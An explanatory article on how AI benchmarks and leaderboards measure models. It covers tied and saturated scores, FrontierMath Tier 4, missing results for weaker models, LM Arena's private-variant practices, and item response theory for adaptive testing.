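In the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge, the top scores bunched together far from the maximum. Teams built AI agents to plan and carry out maintenance on industrial equipment such as chillers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the competition's leaderboards worked.

The public leaderboards used only 11 scenarios, so each scenario was worth 9.1 percentage points. In the planning track, four of the 20 teams tied for first place with 72.73% (eight of 11 scenarios), and the 20 teams had only eight different scores. The standard error of a score of 8 out of 11 is about 13 percentage points, so the test could not have separated the leaders reliably even without a tie.

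No team got beyond eight scenarios, but eight may not be the ceiling. Every team had to use the language model Llama 3 70B and could change only the prompts and the planning code around it. The remaining scenarios may have been too hard for that model, in which case a better one would have broken the tie.

The organisers then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios. In the planning track, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69, so the public leaderboard was still a fair guide to the order of the 20 teams, although it could not separate the top four.

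The other track held the plan fixed and let teams improve how the agents carried it out. It had a single public leader, but public and hidden scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.13), though this estimate is rough because there were only 13 teams. The leader fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, while two teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. The leaderboard with the four-way tie was a better guide to hidden performance, so checking for ties at the top would have misidentified which leaderboard was less informative.

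### From 5% to 98% in 14 months

FrontierMath Tier 4 went quickly from nearly unsolvable to nearly solved. Epoch AI added it to FrontierMath in July 2025 as a set of 50 research-level problems, most of them written by mathematics professors and postdocs who each spent weeks on the work. Epoch AI had warned that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. At launch, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that a few days later the leader had 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems, and most other leading models had 0%.

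Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose slowly at first. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, then a record (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

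Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the June 2026 revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. Some of the increase from 38% to 83% may come from those repairs, but they can't explain much of the overall rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible, three correct answers on the roughly 29 sound private problems would have been a score of about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that in November 2025, Epoch AI also increased the amount of text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching the limit.

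Leaked answers are another possible explanation, since OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. The difference was not statistically significant, but if anything, it is evidence against leakage for that model. Tier 4 lasted 14 months with expert authors and mostly private problems, two of the features that might be expected to make a test last.

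Epoch AI's verdict also shows that people mean different things by "saturated". Epoch AI announced it when models had, between them, solved every problem at least once, whereas the index measures how far apart the leading models' scores are. For the three scores of 97.6%, 90.2% and 83.0% on 41 problems, a top-three version of the index is 0.44, which is only moderate saturation.

FrontierMath Erdős gives the opposite result. GPT-6 Astra solved two of its 68 problems, and the other four systems that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none. The index is therefore 0.78, which counts as high saturation, even though almost all of the problems remain unsolved. Retiring benchmarks in order of their index would remove this new one first.

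### When saturation is good news

Some benchmarks should saturate. Akhtar and colleagues argue that when top models all score near the ceiling of a sound test of a clearly defined ability, they may have mastered the task. A developer who needs software to read dates from invoices would be pleased if every good model scored 99% on a test of that, and would not need a harder version.

There is some evidence of mastery on Tier 4. 量子位 reports that Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. This is stronger evidence than the score because it concerns how the model reached the answer. But it covers only one problem, and few benchmarks have authors who read the solutions.

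For most tests, other explanations are harder to rule out. The best score on MATH was 6.9% in 2021, and OpenAI's o3 later reached 99.2% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Much of that rise must come from models getting better at mathematics, but Akhtar and colleagues list the test as contaminated, which means that some of its problems may have been in the models' training data. They found documented flaws, such as wrong answers, leaked items or unbalanced data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

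Ott and colleagues were more worried about saturation. They warned that a nearly saturated benchmark can mislead if it stays in use, because further gains come increasingly from fitting the test's quirks and don't carry over to other data. The two positions are compatible, since a high score on a sound test is good news about the models even if the last few points on a long-used test are weak evidence of progress. Finding out which case applies requires checking the test items or writing new ones of the same kind.

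### Everything below fifth place

Akhtar and colleagues used the top five scores partly because most of their benchmarks had results for only five to seven recent, highly capable models, and including more scores would have mixed the leaders with older or less relevant models. This is sensible for a study of the leaders, but it means no model below fifth place can affect the result.

In the invented eight-model leaderboard at the start, the top five scores range from 95.5% down to 62.5% on 200 questions. The saturation index for those five is 0.004, which is very low, although the top three scores are too close to tell apart. For the top three alone, the index is 0.99, which is very high. Neither figure would change if models F, G and H were removed, or if fifty more models were added at the guessing score.

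## Why results for weaker models go missing

Most of the tables in Akhtar and colleagues' study were so short because researchers, testers, developers and leaderboard operators all choose which results to produce and keep, and most of their choices favour the best models. The mathematics of tests doesn't explain the missing results, because even a score at the floor could be published.

### Publication

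A researcher whose model falls short of the best published score has less reason to write it up, and reviewers may be less willing to accept the paper. Both effects are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. Those who worked on language processing described pressure to compare their work with the state of the art. The four who worked on human-computer interaction or on systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

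The eight participants were five PhD students, a master's student and two postdocs, recruited through one university department and personal contacts. Eight people are too few to show how common the pressure is, and a demand for comparison with the best model is not the same as a rejection. Sadeghi and colleagues describe the effect of leaderboards on everyday research as uncharted. A survey of published papers couldn't settle the question either, because the missing results were never published. But if the difference between fields is real, the losses would be worst in language processing, which also produces many of the benchmark scores.

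### What independent testers choose to run

Independent testers have limited time and money. Epoch AI tries to cover as many models as it can in its Capabilities Index but concentrates on those plausibly at the frontier. When the index came out, staff acknowledged that this made coverage of smaller models patchier. They also left out models from before 2023. The method could have handled those models, but they had so few scores that the estimates might have misled readers.

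A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to enter the index. This rule keeps out very noisy estimates, but it is much easier to meet for a large company that publishes many scores with each release. A university group that reports three scores has to wait for someone else to run a fourth test, and outside testers usually start with the frontier models.

Developers may also publish only the scores that make a model look good. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, since these results are published whether they are good or bad. Smaller models get fewer independent tests, so their estimates probably depend more on what their developers chose to report. A weak model is therefore more likely to be missing from the index, and if it appears, its estimate may be too high.

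### Separate tests for strong and weak models

Even when developers of strong and weak models both publish many scores, they may use different tests. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared Indian models with four leading ones (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max), using only scores collected from public sources in August 2026. The table gives each group's best score on seven general tests. All the Indian scores in the table belong to Sarvam AI's Sarvam-105B.

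| Test | Leading models | Mid-sized models | Indian models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | not reported | not reported | 90.6% |
| MATH-500 | not reported | not reported | 98.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6% | not reported | 81.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1% | 87.2% | 78.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 46.0% | 11.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | not reported | not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | not reported | not reported |

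The Indian models look strongest on MMLU and MATH-500, but none of the four leading models has a reported score on either. Agarwal and Jain attribute the missing scores to saturation. In an older result, OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2% on MATH-500, answering three more questions correctly than Sarvam-105B. That gap is too small to rank the two models, let alone show how far Sarvam-105B is behind the current leaders.

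Only three of the seven tests have scores for both the leading and the Indian models, and on those the leading models are ahead by about 10, 15 and 54 percentage points. The mid-sized models are also well ahead of Sarvam-105B on the two tests they share, but part of that lead may reflect size. The mid-sized models' scores on both tests come from Inkling, which uses about 41 billion parameters at a time, compared with about 10 billion for Sarvam-105B.

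Averaging only the available scores would hide nearly all of the difference between the leading models and Sarvam-105B. The leading models average 74.6% on the five tests for which they have scores, and Sarvam-105B averages 72.2% on its own five. On the three tests they share, the averages are 83.5% and 57.2%. Counting each missing score as zero also hides the difference, giving averages of 53.3% and 51.5% over all seven tests.

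A score may be listed as "not reported" because the developer never ran the test, ran it but kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered it irrelevant. Agarwal and Jain point out that the public record doesn't show which. A missing MMLU score for a leading model probably means a high score, since developers tend to drop a test once their models do very well on it. A missing ARC-AGI-3 score for a small model could mean a score near zero, or that nobody paid to run the test.

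If developers hold back their bad results, the remaining scores are too high on average, and adding more scores selected the same way won't correct the error. If the missing scores were unrelated to how well the models would have done, an analyst could ignore them and lose only some precision.

Some developers publish almost no test results. The Indian government supports 12 organisations developing models, and Agarwal and Jain found no standard test results for 10 of them in the eight fields they studied. One of the 10, Gnani AI, had reported 37.99% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which was outside those fields. Others among the 10 may have working models without public scores, or no finished model yet. Because a funder can't tell a weak model from an untested one, Agarwal and Jain argue that reviews of publicly funded AI programmes should also consider whether developers disclose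 their results.

### Retired and rarely shown models

A model can also disappear from a leaderboard after it has been listed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, using several sources totaling about two million comparisons and covering 243 public models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the platform.

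"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that 205 of the 243 models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of retired or inactive models was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 89% for fully open-source ones.

Some of the remaining models appeared more often than others. Between January and March 2025, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small company, exceeded 3.3%. These are daily peaks, so they exaggerate the usual difference. Over a longer period, proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

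These figures sort models by developer and licence, and some open models are strong, so the figures don't directly show how weaker models fared. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. Its rules also allowed it to retire a model when several companies offered better ones at the same price or less.

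The operators also objected that the share of open models was 40.9% by their own statistics, not the 9% or so that they attributed to the study. But the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the study's figure is 38.6%, close to the operators' own.

Retiring models shortens the table and also affects the ratings. The platform infers how two models compare from their results against shared opponents, which works only if conditions stay much the same. But the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so the rating of a model retired early is based on an older mix of prompts.

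Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. Over 2,000 comparisons, the mix shifted from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. When D dropped out halfway, the four models finished in a different order than when D stayed. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure the distortion on the real platform, because the researchers chose the win rates.

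Rating weak models well also requires opponents near their level. On the platform's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a vote between models that far apart carries only a third as much information as a vote between equals. If the platform has retired most of the other weak models, each vote on a remaining one reveals less about it. If one group of models always loses to the rest, the method can't produce a finite rating gap between the two groups.

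### Private variants

Developers could also keep the scores of weaker models off the platform's public table from the start, by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the one that did best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. No academic laboratory tested private models in the period they studied, and the researchers suspected that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that large companies submitted more models because they built more.

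The two sides also disagreed about how much this selection raises the published score. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to fade as new votes arrived. However, *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the platform, describes a simulation of identical submissions, which captures only the effect of luck. A developer who tests variants that differ can also find a better one, which LMArena considers a benefit of the service.

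The rules have since changed in some of the ways the critics wanted. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April 30, 2026 version of the rules, labels the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It still allows the operators to show new and leading models more often, but they reweight the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting doesn't add votes, so a rarely shown model still gets a less precise rating.

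The platform still does not publish every score, which was the critics' main request. Under the newer rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers still receive the results of anonymous variants privately and can withdraw a variant during testing. The rules also restrict the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models". This condition, which the April version lacked, seems to exclude models that small groups adapt from someone else's.

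Small models from established developers can still get onto leaderboards. Arena added three Granite 4.2 models on September 1, 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, and the smallest has 3 billion parameters, judging by its name. But another leaderboard, Android Bench, archived the small open models Qwen 3.5 9B and GPT OSS 20B on July 8, 2026, according to Android Developers' *Changelog*. It archived the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 the same day, so age was probably part of the reason.

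### The collections that closed in 2025

Between March and July 2025, three public collections of results closed or made plans to stop taking new entries. The greatest loss for weaker models was probably the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face had run since 2023. The leaderboard evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*.

The leaderboard began because published scores were hard to compare. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that developers often gave no code to reproduce their scores, or chose prompts and settings that suited their own models. Hugging Face therefore ran every model on the same questions in the same order, which allowed a fair comparison between a hobbyist's small model and a large company's open one. In June 2024, it switched to harder tests because scores had levelled off, so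 a model from before the switch had no score on the new tests unless someone ran it again.

In March 2025, the user burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was being retired and suggested several others, starting with Chatbot Arena for finding the best model. One person who trained small models replied angrily that there was now nowhere to compare them with others, because the suggested leaderboards covered only the large providers' models. The 11,000 evaluations are much stronger evidence of demand than this single complaint. The old results remain in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* and can still be used to compare older models.

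The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced on its *Leaderboards* site that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025. It would keep past results visible but accept no new ones.

Meta closed Papers With Code, the source of Ott and colleagues' benchmarks, in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) reports that the old address now leads to a Hugging Face list of popular papers, without the leaderboards, although a frozen copy of the data survives. CodeSOTA counts 9,327 benchmarks on the site when it closed, but it presents itself as a successor and so has an interest in stressing the loss. CodeSOTA itself lists just over 286 benchmarks and 143 models.

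The PapersWithCode name returned in May 2026, when a Hugging Face engineer launched a new version at a different web address. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 results after the first week. The work had begun with well-known papers that held record scores, so results for weaker models were again likely to be added later, if at all.

Hugging Face has also built a different kind of replacement, Community Evals, which links models to benchmarks and keeps a visible history of submitted scores (InfoQ, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, scores stored with a model appear automatically on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. This makes it easy to add a small model to a leaderboard, but someone else now has to run the test and submit the result, which the Open LLM Leaderboard used to do itself.

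### The case for leaving weaker models out

The people who run leaderboards have a reasonable defence for leaving out weaker models. LMArena writes, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." A vote on two poor models contributes little to that purpose, and the volunteer who casts it has to read two poor answers. Testing can also be expensive. The budget for FrontierMath Erdős was $20,400 per system, and a small model would almost certainly score zero on every problem.

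Cost is a much weaker reason to leave a model out of ordinary tests. At the price Roodman and Bye give for GPT-5.6 Luna, running it on a thousand questions from a PhD-level science exam would cost about 40 cents. Staff still have to set up the run and check the results, but the computing cost is no reason to omit such a cheap model.

The best model also depends on what the user needs. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* describes leaderboards as a way to find the best model "for a specific use case". For someone who needs a small or cheap model, the best choice may rank fortieth or be missing from the table. Seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed wanted leaderboards to show cost, but that would help such users only if the leaderboards included cheap models.

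Without those results, people have to rely on other advice. Seven of the eight researchers chose models mainly because colleagues or other contacts recommended them, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. One picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Such recommendations favour models that are already popular, so they are unlikely to include a good small model that nobody has tested.

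## Choosing questions to suit each model

A test with questions of every difficulty wastes many of them on any one model. Some computerised exams avoid this by choosing each question to suit the person taking the exam. A tester can do the same with models by keeping a large stock of questions and giving each model only those near its level. Models then answer different questions, so their percentages of correct answers are no longer comparable. The tester also has to know beforehand how hard each question is.

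The usual tool for this is the two-parameter item response model. It gives the probability P that a model answers an item correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. This is the S-curve from earlier, with a controlling its steepness. A model one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. The formula has no term for guessing, so it predicts scores that are too low for very weak models on multiple-choice questions.

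To find these numbers, a tester starts from a table of past answers, with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a standard way to do the fitting:

1. Guess each model's ability from its share of correct answers and each item's difficulty from the share of models that got it right. Give every item the same discrimination.
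2. Hold the items fixed, and find the ability that makes each model's row of answers most probable.
3. Hold the abilities fixed, and find the difficulty and discrimination that make each item's column most probable.
4. Rescale the results, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The rescaling is necessary because P depends only on a(θ − b). The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double all abilities and difficulties and halve every discrimination. Testers therefore choose a convention, such as an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The procedure can also stop at a good fit that is not the best one.

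An item that half of the models get right has high discrimination if those models are the stronger half, and discrimination close to zero if they are scattered over the whole range of ability. A value that low can indicate a faulty item, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-discrimination items had wrong labels.

### Same accuracy, different ability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. For example, a test might have four items with a difficulty of 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. If one model gets only the first pair right and another gets only the second, both score 50%. But if the tester assumes beforehand that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, the first model's estimated ability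 is about 0.5 and the second's is about −0.5.

When all models answer the same questions, a model's estimate depends only on the total discrimination of the questions it got right, not on their difficulty. If every question had the same discrimination, a model that solved only the five hardest would get the same estimate as one that solved only the five easiest. Difficulty does affect the estimates when models answer different questions.

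Giving less weight to low-discrimination items makes sense if those items are faulty, but it is harder to defend if they test a separate skill that few strong models have.

### An adaptive test step by step

After the items are calibrated, an adaptive test starts with an estimate of the model's ability. It then repeatedly gives the model the unused item that is most informative at that ability and updates the estimate, until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. If all items discriminate equally, the most informative one is the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.

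The table shows the first three steps for a weak model. All the items have a discrimination of 1, and the starting assumption is again a standard normal distribution. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues estimate abilities the same way in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026).

| Item difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | wrong | −0.40 | 0.90 |
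| −0.40 | wrong | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| −0.74 | right | −0.45 | 0.76 |

Each estimate settles where the forces from the answers and the starting assumption balance. A wrong answer pushes the estimate down with a force equal to P, the chance of success at that ability, because failing an easy question is stronger evidence of weakness. A right answer pushes it up with a force of 1 − P. The starting assumption pulls the estimate towards 0 with a force equal to its distance from 0. After the first answer, which is wrong, the forces balance at −0.40, where P is also 0.40. After the second, also wrong, the downward forces of 0.32 and 0.42 balance the pull towards 0 at −0.74. The third answer is right and adds an upward force of 0.43, so the estimate rises to −0.45, where the downward forces are 0.39 and 0.49.

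Three questions leave a lot of uncertainty. With a discrimination of 1, a question adds at most 0.25 units of information, so a standard error of 0.3 takes at least 41 questions and a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 396. With a discrimination of 2, the minimums fall to 11 and 99. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses standard errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as stopping points, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. Because the first estimates are so rough, some testers start with a fixed set of questions. In the experiments of *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), every model answers the same ten questions before the adaptive part begins.

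The reduction in questions is largest for models far from the middle of the scale. But the percentage of correct answers is useless as a score, because the test continually moves every model towards questions it has an even chance of answering correctly.

The standard error assumes that, for a model of a given ability, success on one question is independent of success on the others. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this assumption, because their errors vary systematically with wording, formatting and context. A model that can't handle one answer format may fail every question that uses it. The formula treats those failures as independent evidence, so an adaptive test could stop too early.

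### Fluid Benchmarking

In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed language-processing leaderboards built on this theory in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*. Takayama and Shimizu describe that paper as a Bayesian study of how reliable leaderboards are, which examples are informative and which contain annotation errors. According to Hofmann and colleagues, researchers in language processing had used adaptive testing only for the cold start problem, which arises when a new system has no results yet.

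Their own method, Fluid Benchmarking, uses it for the whole evaluation. They fitted the items in six benchmarks (ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande) to the answers of 102 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They left out fine-tuned and merged models because clusters of very similar models could distort the fit. They also left out relatives of the models they planned to test. The method therefore relied on a public collection of detailed results for many models, and that leaderboard no longer accepts new models.

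The researchers then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints (copies saved during training) from each of six models. Four had about 7 billion parameters, one had 2.8 billion and one had 65 billion. The early checkpoints were very weak, so the experiment covered a wide range of ability.

The table gives two of their measures, averaged over models and benchmarks. Rank distance is the number of places by which a prediction from one benchmark misses a model's rank on another benchmark that tests a similar ability. Variation is the sum of the score's rises and falls between successive checkpoints, divided by its net change over the whole run. A score that only rose would have a variation of about 1.

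| Items | Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Chosen items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank distance | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | Rank distance | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | Rank distance | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | Rank distance | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 10 | Variation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | Variation | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | Variation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
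| 500 | Variation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 50 items, Fluid Benchmarking cut the rank distance from 15.2 to 8.8 and the variation from 19.1 to 6.5. With 500 items, it improved the rank distance by less than one place. Random samples of 100 items predicted ranks worse than random samples of 50, so some of the smaller differences in the table are probably due to chance.

The middle column separates the effect of scoring by ability from the effect of choosing the items. With 50 items, switching from accuracy to ability accounted for 4.1 of the 6.4 places gained, and choosing the items accounted for the other 2.3. Item choice did more to reduce variation, cutting it by 9.2 points compared with 3.4 from scoring. With 500 items, ability scoring alone slightly increased variation, and item choice then more than halved it. A leaderboard with complete results could therefore get much of the improvement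 in ranking by rescoring existing answers, but a developer who wants a smooth training curve needs the adaptive test.

Even 50 chosen items did slightly better than accuracy on the full benchmarks, which had a rank distance of 9.1 and a variation of 23.8. That variation is suspiciously high, more than twice the figure for 500 random items, although extra questions should make a score steadier. This is probably because the measure divides by the net change, so a run that ends close to where it started gets a huge value. The sizes of the drops in variation may therefore be unreliable. A third measure, based on how consistently later checkpoints outscore earlier ones, avoids this problem and also favours Fluid Benchmarking, which raised it from 0.62 to 0.86 with 50 items, where 1 means that the score never fell.

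### What weak models gain

Some of the biggest gains were for small models. With 100 items, the rank distance for Pythia-2.8B, the smallest of the six, fell from 23.1 to 8.1. For Pythia-6.9B it fell from 28.1 to 11.6, and for the much larger K2-65B from 5.1 to 2.1. Almost all of Pythia-2.8B's gain came from the scoring, since random items scored by ability already cut its rank distance to 8.3.

Weak checkpoints also needed few items to test. In one experiment on HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The earliest checkpoints of OLMo1-7B needed about 20 items, and those midway through training needed more than 80. Both numbers are a tiny fraction of HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 items.

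Late in training, the adaptive test delayed saturation. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability kept rising. Adaptive tests also avoided most mislabelled questions, because a wrong answer key usually gives an item low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

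However, an adaptive test can't give a weak model an easy question if the benchmark has none. With 100 items, the measure of steady improvement rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on HellaSwag but only from 0.51 to 0.67 on MMLU. MMLU may have too few questions that a small model can answer early in training. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* that models with 7 billion parameters still scored near chance on MMLU after training on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

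Guessing makes this worse, because the two-parameter formula counts a lucky answer as evidence of ability. The effect is limited while a benchmark has enough easy items, since the test rarely gives a weak model a question far above its level. Once the easy items run out, lucky answers to hard questions raise the model's estimated ability. Adaptive testing would do little for weak models on a benchmark like FrontierMath Erdős, where nearly every item is too hard for them.

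### Whether the method adds noise

Madaan and colleagues had earlier warned of a "false promise of item response theory for LLMs". They trained ten models that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters. The spread in these models' scores is noise when comparing two training methods. The researchers then replaced each full benchmark with 100 items selected by tinyBenchmarks, an existing method that uses item response theory.

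| Benchmark | Full size | Spread on full benchmark (points) | Spread on 100 selected items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 2.06 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 1.16 |

The spread grew on all three benchmarks, almost tenfold on HellaSwag. But this compares a short test with a full benchmark, and shorter tests are noisier. If the noise were independent from item to item, cutting HellaSwag from 10,042 items to 100 would multiply the spread by √(10,042/100), or about 10, giving 2.1 points. The same calculation gives 2.7 points for ARC Challenge and 1.5 for GSM8K, both higher than the actual figures. Test length could therefore explain the whole increase.

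Hofmann and colleagues made the fairer comparison with random tests of the same length, which supported part of the criticism. The 100 items from tinyBenchmarks had a variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items. The researchers attribute this to using one fixed set of items for all models, since their own method reduced the variation to 6.1 with 100 items suited to each checkpoint. Their method therefore works well for following a single training run. They did not repeat the comparison between seeds, so it is less certain that adaptive tests would also help a developer choose between two training methods.

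Madaan and colleagues also objected that an item's discrimination may not carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. Items that discriminated well among 56 models often discriminated poorly among the 14 best. They measured discrimination as the correlation between success on an item and overall performance, and this correlation must drop to zero once every model gets the item right. The slope of an S-curve doesn't have to drop when that happens, so the finding is weaker evidence against the two-parameter formula. The problem also mainly affects strong models, since an item that all of the best models solve may still be very useful for comparing weak ones.

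### Items that every model fails

Some items are too hard for every model in the table of past answers. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the fit gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones will quickly reach those items, and the test then has no basis for choosing among them. The researchers recommend refitting the items regularly with results from newer models.

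The same thing happens with items that every earlier model solved. They all look equally easy, so the results don't show which of them would suit a model weaker than any in the table. Refitting the items with results from leading models alone makes this worse, because those models solve more of the easy items. Testers have to keep old and weak models in the data to preserve the lower end of the scale.

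If a model gets every answer wrong, its most probable ability is minus infinity unless the analysis starts with an assumption about abilities. Such an assumption makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on what is assumed. *Latency-Response Theory Model* removed models with no correct answers before analysing results from three sets of competition mathematics problems.

### Few models and many questions

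Benchmarks often have far more questions than models tested, whereas an exam for people may have thousands of test-takers and far fewer questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted its items to the answers of 29 models, so each item's success rate could take only 30 different values.

With so few models, discrimination estimates can be far too high. If every model above a certain ability happens to pass an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, and the estimate grows without limit. An adaptive test then selects these items, because an item's information rises with the square of its discrimination.

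Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem with results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They split the models into two halves at random, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured the same items again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar set. A simple fix, adding prior assumptions that made extreme values less likely, raised these figures to 68% and 76%, but the items still lost a quarter to a third of their discrimination.

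A larger simulation study, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), was more cautious. It compared four fitting methods under 18,000 sets of conditions based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. More data would help when there are few models, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) has set up a shared repository of item-level results that researchers can use for fitting.

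The benefit of choosing items may also shrink quickly as more items are used. On three of the safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues predicted the full score from ten adaptively chosen items with 18% to 34% less error than from ten random ones. By 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. This is partly because the full score counts every item equally, so a random sample is well suited to predicting it. For a composite of all eight benchmarks, adaptive choice stayed more accurate for longer, and the two methods became hard to distinguish only beyond 100 items.

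### Other languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether item parameters fitted to answers in English can be reused to evaluate models in other languages, such as Swahili or Telugu. They used answers from about 100 models with under 20 billion parameters to translated versions of a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages and a knowledge benchmark based on MMLU in seven.

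Item difficulty carried over fairly well between languages, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5. The correlation for discrimination was only about 0.10, although the estimates within each language were consistent when the researchers split the models into two halves. An item that separates good models from bad ones in one language may therefore not do so in another.

To see how much this matters, Dhar and colleagues chose the most informative half of the items in one language and used them to rank new models in another. On the mathematics benchmark, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.96 with the ranking from all items, so the unstable discriminations did no harm. On the knowledge benchmark, the correlation was 0.78. A simpler formula that ignores discrimination raised it to 0.88, so that formula is the safer choice for translated tests.

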